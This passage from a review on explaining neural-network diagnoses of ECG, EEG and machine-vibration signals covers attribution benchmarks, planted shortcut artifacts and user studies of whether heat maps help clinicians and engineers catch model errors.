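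The researchers measured agreement with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two marked areas divided by their combined size. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Attributions computed on the 12-lead ECG and transferred to the CineECG path scored 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.62). The same kind of attribution on the ordinary ECG scored 0.47 (0.44 to 0.52).

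This is weak evidence for the new format. The researchers chose the attribution method, the processing and the colour threshold that gave the best scores on these same 20 cases. The experts also marked the two formats independently, so the two scores are based on comparing the maps with different sets of marks.

A score of 0.56 is also less impressive than it seems. Each signal lasted 400 milliseconds, and the researchers treated the first 150 as the QRS region. If an expert marked that whole region, a map that coloured the entire signal would score 0.55.

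In the CineECG format, the maps matched the experts' marks better when the network and the experts disagreed about the diagnosis (0.57) than when they agreed (0.50). Dobiczek and colleagues take this to mean that the attributions can locate an abnormality even when the network's classification is wrong. With 20 cases, the difference could be chance. But if it is real, a doctor should not treat a sensible-looking map as a sign that the diagnosis is correct.

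### Fault frequencies in bearings

For bearings, the calculated fault frequencies replace experts' marks. Decker and colleagues measured the share of the attribution that fell on those frequencies, counting the outer ring's fault frequency and ten of its multiples and allowing a deviation of 2% for each. For the bearing described earlier, turning at 1,500 revolutions per minute, these bands would cover about 240 Hz of a spectrum that extends to 32,000 Hz. If the attribution were spread evenly across the spectrum, less than 1% of it would therefore fall within the bands.

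They calculated the shares with four methods, including integrated gradients and LIME, so that the results would not depend on the peculiarities of one. All three networks had substantially higher shares for faults that a simple rule could detect from the envelope than for faults the rule missed. This is expected, because a network that detects a fault with no peak at the expected frequency must be using something else. The low share does not show whether the network is using a subtler sign of damage or a recording artifact.

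One real fault illustrates how an engineer might use the attribution maps. The convolutional network detected the fault, and its map was concentrated at the fault frequency. The fully connected network missed the fault, and its map marked several unrelated peaks.

The expected frequencies come from geometry, but nobody knew which frequencies the networks used, so this test only shows whether the maps are plausible. The maps are more credible because the networks with higher shares also detected more faults. A deletion test would be more direct. Engineers could remove the peak at the fault frequency from the envelope, rebuild the vibration signal and see whether the fault score falls.

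### Simulated EEG and real seizures

For *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) searched the literature in November 2021 and found 5,951 publications on EEG and neural networks, but only 33 relevant studies that used an explanation method. Saliency maps were the most common choice.

Researchers simulated EEGs in which the classes differed only in the timing, frequency, or scalp position of a brain response. They trained networks at five noise levels and compared the attributions from 12 methods with the known answer. They also randomised the weights and, separately, the labels.

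DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a reference input, located the response in time and frequency most accurately. Layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient times input were almost as accurate. The maps from all three changed clearly when the researchers randomised the weights or the labels. GradCAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, performed worst overall. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two older methods that had failed the weight-randomisation test on images, also did badly on it here.

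Saliency maps located the response fairly well in time and frequency. But they looked much the same after the network was trained on random labels, so they did not show what distinguished the classes. A researcher who checked only whether the maps marked the right place would have missed this problem.

By contrast, gradients passed the randomisation checks in the original image tests, and saliency maps also did well in the ECG amplitude test. A developer therefore cannot assume that a method validated on one kind of signal will work on another.

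The ranking was different again for position on the scalp, where Grad-CAM and ScoreCAM, a related method, came closest to the true pattern. When the model's weights were randomised, Grad-CAM's maps changed as they should, but ScoreCAM's hardly changed. Grad-CAM's accuracy dropped quickly in the noisiest recordings.

The correct attribution for a real seizure is not known, so Sánchez-Hernández, Torres-Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the Relation between Ictal EEG Features and XAI Explanations*, examined whether attributions are related to measurable properties of the signal. They trained a separate seizure detector for each patient, using three public databases, and scored each EEG channel with SHAP (an approximation of Shapley values) and LIME. They then compared the scores with 14 signal properties, each calculated for the full signal and for three frequency bands, which gave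 56 features.

Most correlations were negligible or low, even for the better detectors. Accuracy averaged 84% on one database, 73% on another and 64% on the third, where guessing would give 50%.

The attributions may still be correct, because the detector may have used an artifact or something that the 56 features do not describe, such as the way a discharge spreads from one channel to the next. But the study suggests that a neurologist could not read these channel scores as a measure of familiar seizure features.

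### A planted artifact in ECGs

For the ECG experiment in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues used PTB-XL, the German collection from the Chagas contest. In half of the recordings from patients with a thickened left ventricle, they replaced the first second of lead II with a constant high value. They then trained a network to recognise 23 heart conditions.

The network learned the shortcut. On clean test recordings, it almost never wrongly reported a thickened ventricle, but when the researchers added the artifact to every test recording, it did so in 43% of patients without the condition. Overall accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%, apparently because it averages over all 23 conditions, so a developer who watched only that figure could have missed the problem.

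To find the affected recordings without inspecting heat maps one by one, Pahde and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to score the network's internal neurons, each of which responds to some learned pattern. This gave each recording a list of scores that showed which patterns had contributed to its diagnosis. They placed recordings with similar lists close together on a plot and looked for groups.

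The affected recordings formed a group, but it did not stand apart from the rest, probably because it made up half of the class, so a search for outliers would have missed it. Two further analyses gave clearer results. Grouping the neurons instead of the recordings revealed an unusual set that responded to the artifact. Another method sorted the recordings by the model's typical ways of reaching the diagnosis, and one of these covered 50% of the test recordings, exactly the share with the artifact.

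A person still has to identify what the members of such a group have in common. That was easy here because a flat line at the start of lead II is obvious in the ECG. Recordings that shared a faint 50 Hz hum would look like ordinary ECGs unless someone plotted their frequencies. Pahde and colleagues also warn that an unusual group may reflect valid medical reasoning that the network rarely needs.

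Once developers identify an artifact, they can try to correct the network. The table shows results on test recordings that all contained the artifact. Accuracy on clean recordings stayed at 96% throughout.

| Correction | False reports of a thickened ventricle | Attribution in the first second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 48% |
| Retrain with a penalty for sensitivity to the marked second | 32% | 57% |
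| Retrain with a penalty for sensitivity to the artifact's internal pattern | 9% | 26% |
| Remove that internal pattern without retraining | 2% | 28% |

Working on the network's internal representation was far more effective than marking the artifact in the input. It also required less labelling, since the developers only had to know which recordings contained the artifact, not where it was.

The last column shows that attribution maps can mislead developers who use them to judge a correction. In the second row, false reports fell while attribution to the one-second window containing the artifact rose, so a developer relying on the map would have concluded that the correction had made the problem worse. In the last row, the window still received 28% of the attribution although the artifact had almost stopped causing false reports. The window is only a tenth of the recording, but it also contains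 real heartbeats in the other leads, so it is not obvious how much attribution it should receive.

Clustering has also exposed artifacts that nobody planted. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal mention earlier EEG work that combined clustering with Grad-CAM and showed that networks learned from artifacts left in the data.

### Artifacts that nobody suspects

In most planted-artifact tests, the researchers know which artifact to look for, but a developer usually does not. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies this difference using image networks that estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis or recognise dog breeds.

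Researchers added an artifact (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. A network counted as faulty if adding the artifact to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, the maps marked it. For the hand X-rays, the maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 with an ideal map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. But the similarity was still 0.46 to 0.61 for a sound network that ignored the tag, so a developer could easily have concluded that this network relied on it too. The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the attribution methods, even for someone who knew about it.

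To simulate a developer who does not suspect the artifact, the researchers then compared the maps that faulty and sound networks produced for images without it. For three of the four methods, the maps for hand X-rays differed, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. But a developer normally has no sound network for comparison, and the difference would not lead them to suspect a tag that is not in the image.

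*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations can help detect unknown artifacts. It argues that explanations often contain information about the artifact, though not necessarily in a form people can see. Pahde and colleagues use clustering to try to extract such information.

Adebayo and colleagues left open whether their findings apply to time series. Vielhaben and colleagues' test on spoken digits suggests a similar difficulty. Only the map over frequency clearly showed the planted noise, and a developer who did not suspect a steady noise might never have made that map. Mains hum is also more like the blurred background than the tag, because it runs through the whole recording.

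Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed networks from 1 ("definitely not" ready to deploy) to 5 ("definitely" ready). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible artifacts but not the other.

Participants who saw only the faulty network's predictions gave it a median rating of 4, and those who also saw heat maps gave it a median of 3, in both cases with or without the warning. The maps therefore made people doubt the network somewhat, but not enough to reject it. The only group with a median of 2 had both the warning and a different kind of explanation, which measures how strongly the output depends on a concept named in advance, such as stripes.

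## Studies with clinicians

Researchers have asked clinicians whether they like and understand explanations of ECG and EEG models, and whether they diagnose better with them, but have seldom tested whether an explanation helps clinicians reject a wrong output. Of seven ECG and EEG studies from 2022 to 2025, only one deliberately gave clinicians wrong advice, and none used a model known to rely on an artifact. The most direct evidence is from a randomised study with chest X-rays, where heat maps made no clear difference when the model relied on a shortcut.

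### Whether clinicians like heat maps

In *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia Detection from Electrocardiograms*, Beck and John (2025) asked five clinical stakeholders to compare two ways of explaining an arrhythmia detector's predictions. The first was a heat map that coloured important parts of the ECG red and unimportant parts green. The second was a counterfactual, a version of the patient's ECG changed just enough for the model to classify it as normal, shown beside the original and an average ECG for the predicted arrhythmia. All five preferred the heat map because it clearly highlighted the parts that most influenced the model's prediction.

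The survey measured only preference, because it used example pictures and involved no diagnosis. A heat map is quicker to read than three curves, but it shows only that something about the QRS complex mattered, while a counterfactual can show that the complex would have to be narrower. Arends and colleagues also recommended counterfactual explanations. Two of the four methods that Beck and John applied to their own network produced cluttered heat maps, and the maps for early atrial beats did not consistently match how a person would recognise those beats.

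*Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps* (Riek and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which three clinicians judged heat maps from a network that, like Queen of Hearts, looks for blocked coronary arteries. The clinicians read 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain and estimated how likely a blockage was, then saw the heat maps and answered questions on a scale from −3 to +3. On average, they rated the maps 0.96 for clinical relevance and 0.66 for helpfulness, and their confidence in the model's predictions 1.71.

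The clinicians found the maps only slightly helpful, so the maps were probably not the main source of their confidence in the model. Their combined readings were about as accurate as the model's (AUC 0.855 against 0.872), so they may have been confident because they agreed with many of its answers. They noticed that the maps often emphasised leads I and aVL even when other leads showed obvious changes in the ST segment. Riek and colleagues think this is partly because the network's layers combine the leads. The clinicians gave their diagnoses before seeing the maps, so the study could not show whether a map would have changed any of them.

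The review *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar pattern across ECG research. Clinicians rarely treat patients differently because of heat maps. They find the maps somewhat helpful, mostly as reassurance, which is useful only if the model is right.

### Whether clinicians can tell what the model used

Neural networks can often tell a patient's sex from an ECG, which doctors cannot do. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* (2023), Storås, Andersen and colleagues trained a network for this task on the German PTB-XL collection, and it classified 74% of the test recordings correctly. Two doctors with experience in general and internal medicine, diabetes and endocrinology then tried to work out from Grad-CAM heat maps which features of the ECG the network used. Without knowing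 the patients' sex, they examined, among other maps, 15 for normal ECGs that the network had classified with the highest certainty.

Neither doctor found a feature that the maps consistently highlighted. They had expected the maps to highlight the same part of every QRS complex, but the maps usually did not, and the doctors' confidence in the network fell.

*Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, an earlier study that used Grad-CAM, was more encouraging. It reported that such maps could reveal how a network measures wave heights and the intervals between waves. Storås and colleagues suggest that their own maps were less clear because the network processed ten seconds of signal at once, which may have spread the attribution over many beats. They think a median beat might be easier for doctors to interpret, but it would also hide most mains hum,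 so the resulting map could be worse at exposing an artifact.

Some recordings were of poor quality, and the two doctors suspected that the network was reacting to noise. Storås and colleagues thought the heat map method was more likely at fault, since their network's accuracy was acceptable and other networks had done well on the same data. These results do not rule out noise. If men's and women's recordings in PTB-XL differed in noise, a network that used the difference would also do well on test recordings from PTB-XL. Filtering the recordings and running the network again would have been a better check.

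The doctors also asked for the network's predicted probabilities and the distribution of the data, neither of which appears in a heat map. The FDA's guidance on decision support likewise recommends describing the data behind a model.

### What clinicians asked about seizure prediction

A seizure predictor is meant to warn of a seizure many minutes ahead, when neurologists see nothing unusual in the EEG. Pinto, Batista and colleagues (2023), in *The goal of explaining black boxes in EEG seizure prediction*, built three kinds of predictor for each of 40 patients. None worked well; on average, the logistic regressions predicted 13% of a patient's test seizures, the support vector machines 17%, and the convolutional networks 4%. The researchers selected patients with good and poor results, prepared explanations of those patients' models, and interviewed ten data scientists and then ten clinicians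 about the explanations.

For one patient, the explanation led clinicians to suspect an artifact. The logistic regression had predicted all of this patient's test seizures, and five of its seven features measured gamma activity (above 30 Hz). Scalp electrodes capture the brain's gamma activity poorly, so the model might have been detecting muscle jerks that came before the seizures.

Pinto and colleagues had no video of the patient, so they retrained the model several times, using a single feature each time. Before one seizure, slower brain rhythms and the overall strength of the signal worked about as well as gamma activity. The results before the other seizure were more mixed. They concluded that the model had detected a general change in the EEG, and rejected the muscle explanation. I am less sure, because a jerk also moves the electrodes, which can add slow waves and make the whole signal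 stronger.

 The test covered only two seizures in one patient.

The clinicians also wondered whether the predictors worked mainly for patients whose seizures usually occurred at the same time of day. Pinto and colleagues compared the logistic regressions, which used EEG, with an algorithm that used only the time of day. The EEG models predicted 29% of seizures with about an hour and a half under warning, while the time-of-day algorithm predicted 15% with almost three hours under warning, so time of day alone did not explain the EEG models' results. One clinician said that "until proven otherwise, everything is an artefact", and the clinicians also wanted to know how the models would respond when patients ate, got up or scratched their heads.

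The suspicion about muscles came from a short list of named features in an interpretable model, and following it up took new training runs. When the clinicians saw the stretches of EEG that LIME had marked as important to the convolutional networks, they found no pattern. Pinto and colleagues concluded that explanations of seizure predictors serve to improve the system rather than to explain its decisions.

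### Similar past cases for EEG

Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, measured whether people classified EEGs more accurately with help from a partly interpretable model, ProtoPMed-EEG. The model sorts 50-second EEGs from intensive care into six classes: seizures, four patterns that can also harm the patient (periodic or rhythmic, on one side of the brain or both), and everything else.

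The model compares each new EEG with 45 prototypes, which are real recordings from the training data. Each class has five prototypes, and each of the 15 pairs of classes shares one for cases in between. A neural network converts every recording into 1,275 numbers, which define a direction in space. If $\theta_j$ is the angle between the new recording and prototype $j$, the score for class $c$ is

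$$\text{score}_c = \sum_{j=1}^{45} w_{jc}\cdot 64\cos\theta_j.$$

The weight $w_{jc}$ starts at 1 if prototype $j$ belongs to class $c$ and at −1 if it does not, and training then adjusts it. With the starting weights, a recording at an angle of 60° to a seizure prototype would have 32 points added to its seizure score and 32 subtracted from its score for each other class. The prototypes that contributed most can therefore serve as an explanation of the model's answer.

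Barnett and colleagues say these explanations have "perfect fidelity" because the model calculates its answer this way. That is true of the last steps, but the 1,275 numbers come from an ordinary neural network. The researchers acknowledge that a clinician still has to infer which qualities made two recordings similar. If both contained the same muscle artifact, the model might match them for that reason, and the display would not show this.

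Eight people completed the user study, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, none of them EEG experts. Each classified the same 100 EEGs twice, two weeks apart, once with help and once without. Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and all eight improved, by between 11 and 39 percentage points. Practice does not explain the gain, because the three people who had help in the first round were 20 points more accurate with it than without it. The gain was 27 points for the five who had help in the second round.

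The design does not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. The screen showed one similar prototype next to a bar chart of the model's probabilities for each class, and no group saw the bar chart alone. A user could have ignored the prototype and chosen the class with the tallest bar. People took longer with help, 32 seconds per EEG instead of 25, so they may well have studied the prototype. But one user singled out the probabilities as useful, and another thought the model struggled most to find comparable EEGs.

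The study also provides little evidence about how users respond to wrong advice. The researchers chose EEGs on which experts largely agreed, which were probably easier for the model too, and they did not separately report users' performance when the model was wrong. Agreement between users rose from 47% to 62%, but people who follow the same advice will agree more even when it is wrong.

Advice alone can help users a lot when the model is more accurate than they are. In *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026), a network that detects heart muscle disease was 83% accurate on 403 ECGs, while six physicians averaged 65% without it. Copying its answers would have raised the physicians' average by 18 percentage points. The physicians did improve with the network's help, but the study, like Barnett's, only compared help with no help.

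### Advice with and without an explanation

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) had eight sleep professionals mark arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep visible in the EEG, in about 12 hours of recordings each. The professionals worked alone, with a neural network's suggestions but no explanations, or with both. The explanations included heat maps of the ten most important channels, the network's confidence and its decision threshold. Some of the help was available from the start, and some only as a check after the person had finished.

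When participants used the network as a check, their median performance on individual arousals was about 30% better with explanations than without. The explanations also slowed the work. Seven of the eight participants would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

This is the most favourable result for explanations of biosignals, but it does not show that the heat maps caused the improvement. The confidence scores alone might have done so, by telling people which suggestions to check. The researchers also measured performance against the same clinical standard that they had used to train the network. One of their measures, the benefit ratio, shows why this matters:

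$$B = \frac{F_{\text{team}} - F_{\text{human}}}{F_{\text{AI}} - F_{\text{human}}},$$

where $F$ is the F1 score, which combines the share of true arousals found with the share of marks that are correct. If a person scores 0.5 alone, the network 0.8 and the two together 0.74, the ratio is 0.8. Anyone who accepted every suggestion and added nothing would get a ratio of 1. An explanation that merely made people more compliant could therefore look beneficial, as long as the network was better than they were.

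Studies with medical images have found smaller effects. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested an explanation similar to Barnett's, which compares a new image with parts of earlier ones. Ten clinicians estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with both predictions and explanations. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the predictions, and to 14.3 when explanations were added. Predictions alone accounted for 85% of the improvement, and the rest could have been due to chance. If EEG readers responded similarly, most of the gain in Barnett's study would have come from the model's predictions.

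The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions and to 88.5% with heat maps as well, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

Individual clinicians in the ultrasound study often differed widely from the average. One agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate. Those who said the explanations had helped tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. A hospital therefore could not easily decide in advance which staff should see explanations.

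Nicolson and colleagues also measured how often clinicians relied on the model appropriately, meaning that they followed it when it was more accurate than their own estimate and did not follow it when it was less accurate. Clinicians did this in 66% of decisions without explanations and 69% with them, again not a significant difference. They nevertheless became slightly more confident in their estimates.

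### Wrong advice with a written explanation

*Painting the Black Box White* (2023), by Cabitza and colleagues, is the ECG study that deliberately included wrong advice. They asked 25 cardiology residents and 19 specialists in Siena to diagnose 20 ECGs with help from what appeared to be an AI system, but a cardiologist had written the explanations. The suggested diagnosis was correct in 70% of cases. The explanation was wrong or not fully relevant in eight cases, all of medium or high difficulty.

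A typical explanation for a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation mentioned missing P waves and irregular QRS complexes, which a cardiologist can check against the ECG. Participants gave a diagnosis after seeing the advice and could revise it after reading the explanation, so the researchers could count these revisions.

Participants rated wrong explanations about as highly as correct ones. Those who rated the explanations more highly also changed their diagnoses more often. The correlation was 0.52 for changes from a wrong diagnosis to a correct one. For changes from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, it was weaker (0.39) and not statistically significant. Participants also changed their diagnoses more often when the advice was correct, and most often when the explanation was correct too.

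When rating the explanations, participants apparently could not tell good ones from bad ones, but the explanations persuaded them more often when the advice was right. Cabitza and colleagues still see a risk of what they call the white-box paradox, in which a convincing explanation leads someone to make an error.

The study had no group that answered a second time without an explanation, so some people may have changed their minds simply because they looked at the ECG again. The wrong explanations were also mistakes about the heart. Nobody in the study saw an explanation such as "this recording contains 50 Hz hum", which would be correct about the model and would give a cardiologist a good reason to reject its advice.

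Residents gave the explanations higher ratings than specialists did, and only the residents' trust in AI rose significantly during the study. Kraft and colleagues cite a study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians also benefited most from explanations. The clinicians who benefit most may therefore be the least able to notice a bad explanation. Kraft and colleagues also cite Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people often followed even wrong suggestions unless the interface made them stop and think first.

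### Models that relied on shortcuts

Jabbour and colleagues tested heat maps on models they had trained to be biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the experiment. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States read case descriptions, including chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

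The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see a model's predictions alone and 226 to see them with heat maps. Each clinician was due to judge two cases without a model, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a biased one. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which are irrelevant to pneumonia.

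Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with each model.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may therefore have made performance slightly worse or undone up to almost two-thirds of the harm caused by the models, but they are very unlikely to have undone all of it.

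The clinicians did worse with the biased advice than with no advice, which is clear evidence of automation bias but not that heat maps increase it. To support that claim, Nicolson and colleagues cite an earlier study on choosing antidepressants, in which explanations of incorrect recommendations made clinicians' decisions worse.

Jabbour attributes the failure to the need for clinicians to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A doctor who sees a highlighted bone must realise that the colour shows what the model used, that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia, and that the prediction therefore deserves little weight. Even then, the doctor knows only that the model's reasoning was bad. An 80-year-old patient may still have pneumonia, so at best the heat map leaves the doctor to make the diagnosis without the model's help.

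### What carries over to ECG and EEG

Biased advice probably also causes harm in medical monitoring, because the harm does not depend on X-rays, though its size may well differ. Wrong advice might do more damage where clinicians cannot check it against the waveform, as with predictions of low ejection fraction.

Heat maps would probably be no better at revealing a shortcut such as mains hum. The X-ray shortcuts were visible in a particular part of the image, and doctors can easily recognise a bone. Mains hum is spread throughout the recording, and a heat map over time may mark the QRS complexes instead, which would give the clinician no reason to doubt the model.

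Some EEG artifacts might be easier to catch because EEG readers learn to recognise muscle activity and loose electrodes by sight. If a map marked a burst of muscle activity as a seizure, they could notice the error at once. In interviews by Pinto and colleagues, clinicians did consider muscle activity when an explanation suggested it, but they were discussing a model at leisure rather than responding to an alarm.

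Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026), in *From signal to bedside*, call the effect of ECG attributions on clinical decisions "largely unexplored". They propose randomised studies that compare clinicians who see only a model's predictions with clinicians who also see explanations, and that record how often each group overrides the model's errors. Such a trial could settle the question about artifacts, but only if some of the predictions came from a network with a known shortcut, such as the one Pahde and colleagues trained on ECGs with a planted flat line. Researchers would also have to report separately how often clinicians accepted correct and wrong outputs, since a display that makes people accept more of both can still raise average accuracy.

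Such a trial would need far more readers than the three to eight in most of the ECG and EEG studies, or many more cases per reader. Even with 457 clinicians, Jabbour's estimate of the benefit of heat maps had a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Halving that margin with the same design would take roughly 1,800 clinicians. The trial would need fewer if every clinician read some cases with explanations and others without, because each clinician's results could then be compared with their own.

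## Studies with engineers and operators

No published experiment appears to have compared how well practising maintenance engineers judge the same fault alarms with and without attributions. The closest one tested engineering students on simplified sensor data and found no significant effect. Factory workers who inspected photographs of circuit boards did much better with heat maps, but mostly because they overruled fewer of the model's correct outputs. None of these participants worked with a model that had learned a shortcut.

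### Students and a hydraulic system

In *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (2021), Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe asked 24 chemical engineering students to judge whether a valve, pump or cooler was working normally, malfunctioning slightly or failing. In every case the students saw an automated verdict, graphs of sensor readings and a table of probabilities. Depending on the condition, they also saw the weight of each of five readings in the verdict, the rules behind the verdict, both or neither. Each student judged 12 cases per condition.

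The researchers made the system's verdict wrong in 8 of the 48 cases. In four, the system used a reading that the company's rules excluded, and in the other four it gave too much weight to an unreliable reading. A display of the weights could reveal these errors, much as a faithful attribution could reveal that a model relies on hum from a motor's drive.

None of the displays significantly changed students' trust, workload or response time, or how often they identified the right state, accepted correct verdicts or rejected wrong ones. But each student saw only two wrong verdicts per condition, and the study was too small to rule out a large effect. With the weights on display, the odds of rejecting a wrong verdict were 1.43 times as high as without any explanation (95% confidence interval about 0.6 to 3.4).

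The students had also learned to work out the state from the graphs and the table, so they could catch a wrong verdict without an explanation. A shortcut is harder to catch because it often leads to the right verdict. Five averaged readings are also much easier to follow than a vibration signal. Jamieson co-wrote a paper on another experiment on explanations in maintenance, *Human performance consequences of normative and contrastive explanations* (Gentile, Donmez and Jamieson, 2023).

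### Control rooms and other alarms

Studies in simulated control rooms have more participants, but they test AI support as a whole. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups with different levels of support, and the group with the most support had an AI system. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues had 47 participants handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with an AI system that identified the deviation and recommended a procedure. Neither study had a group that received the same advice without an explanation.

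*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) isolated the effect of the explanation, though not in a factory. In two experiments, people checked simplified alerts with and without SHAP values. The values did not significantly affect their performance, but did affect how they reasoned.

The content of an explanation may matter more than its presence. In *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), 45 people tried to work out why a robot had failed and what to do about it. Any explanation helped them identify the failed action, but only explanations that also described the robot's surroundings significantly improved their solutions. An attribution over a vibration signal is closer to the less useful kind, because it can mark a frequency but cannot provide context such as a recent remounting of the sensor.

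Long before neural networks were common, researchers tested explanations on people who diagnose technical faults for a living. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review, lists a 1990 experiment by Lamberti and Wallace with ninety such people, from novices to experts. The participants received advice from an expert system, a program that applies rules written by people, so it could display the relevant rules as an explanation. There seems to be no similar study using neural networks and machine signals.

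### Trust and measured performance

Much of the maintenance literature assumes that explanations help. Maged and colleagues write that users are more likely to trust a model they understand. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) argues that experts find the decisions of opaque models hard to understand and therefore hard to act on. It adds that a system's effectiveness depends much less on the accuracy of its alarms than on how operators respond to them, which is a good reason to measure those responses.

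A survey with the same title, *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024), lists measures researchers could use, including users' satisfaction, comprehension, curiosity and trust, and the joint performance of the person and the system. Only the last measures whether engineers find more faults. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of heat maps on images and notes that the maps often raised people's trust without improving their performance with the model. The review excluded time series, so it does not cover vibration signals.

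Some researchers doubt that attributions suit operators at all. The survey *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) calls attributions "rarely actionable" on the factory floor. Its example is a system that attributes workers' fatigue to heart rate and chest movement but does not suggest what anyone should change. The survey supports its claim with examples rather than measurements.

*Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) replaces the heat map with text. Conventional detectors decide whether an odd reading comes from the process, a failing instrument or corrupted data, and a language model explains the decision in two or three sentences. If an explanation breaks any of the preset rules, the software substitutes a fixed template. Such a display could explicitly identify an artifact, which a heat map cannot do. The evaluation measures how many explanations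 pass the rules, but an operator could still misread or ignore one that passes them all.

### Factory workers and circuit boards

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran the best factory experiment, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which were defective, typically because components were missing, wrong or faulty. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a model's quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of suspected defects. Both groups saw the same scores.

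| | Score alone | Score and heat map | Model without a worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct scores followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong scores overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |

The heat maps raised workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 3.4 to 11.9). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards that workers rejected and the share of faultless boards that they approved. Workers took about five seconds per board in both groups.

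The heat maps helped workers both to follow correct scores and to catch wrong ones, but the evidence on wrong scores comes from very few boards. The model's accuracy implies that it misjudged only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. The percentages in the last row correspond to 126 of 130 wrong scores overruled with heat maps and 95 of 110 without, so workers caught most of the model's errors even without a map.

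About 95% of the reduction in mistakes came from workers no longer overruling the model when it was correct. On the 195 boards that the model judged correctly, the average worker made about 12.7 mistakes without heat maps and 2.7 with them. On the five boards it misjudged, the averages were 0.7 and 0.2. Someone who copied the model's verdict every time would have done almost as well as the average worker with heat maps.

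In the researchers' second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Heat maps again improved balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%. But this time, radiologists with heat maps overruled a smaller share of the wrong scores, 50.8% compared with 57.7% for those without.

Heat maps are probably less useful for vibration data than for these photographs. A photograph of a circuit board shows the defect itself, so when the map marks a spot, the worker can compare it with the faultless board and see that a component is missing. This takes little expertise, and people recruited online with no factory experience gained 6.3 points from the same maps. From a mark at 4,000 Hz in a vibration spectrum, an engineer can tell that metal was ringing, but not whether a pit in the bearing, a loose sensor or a neighbouring machine caused it. To find out, someone may have to stop the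 machine and open it.

The circuit board model was also unlikely to have learned a shortcut. Senoner and colleagues trained it only on faultless boards, so it could not learn to associate a recording condition with defects. It flagged anything that looked different, which could include dust or a change in lighting, but a worker can recognise dust in a photograph.

### Highlights in the wrong place

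A misplaced highlight can make people reject a correct warning. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) showed members of a university participant pool pictures of chocolate moulds with 81 bars each. A simulated AI system indicated whether any bar was faulty, and in half of the experiment a red box also marked the supposed fault.

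In their second experiment, with 30 people, the error rate was 1.9% when the box marked the real fault, compared with 32.7% in the same kind of trial without boxes. In another set of trials, the system correctly reported a fault but the box surrounded an intact bar, and the error rate rose from 29.3% to 54.1%. Eye tracking showed that people looked at the real fault in 54% of these trials, compared with 75% without a box. Many participants seem to have checked the box, found nothing wrong and concluded that the chocolate was fine.

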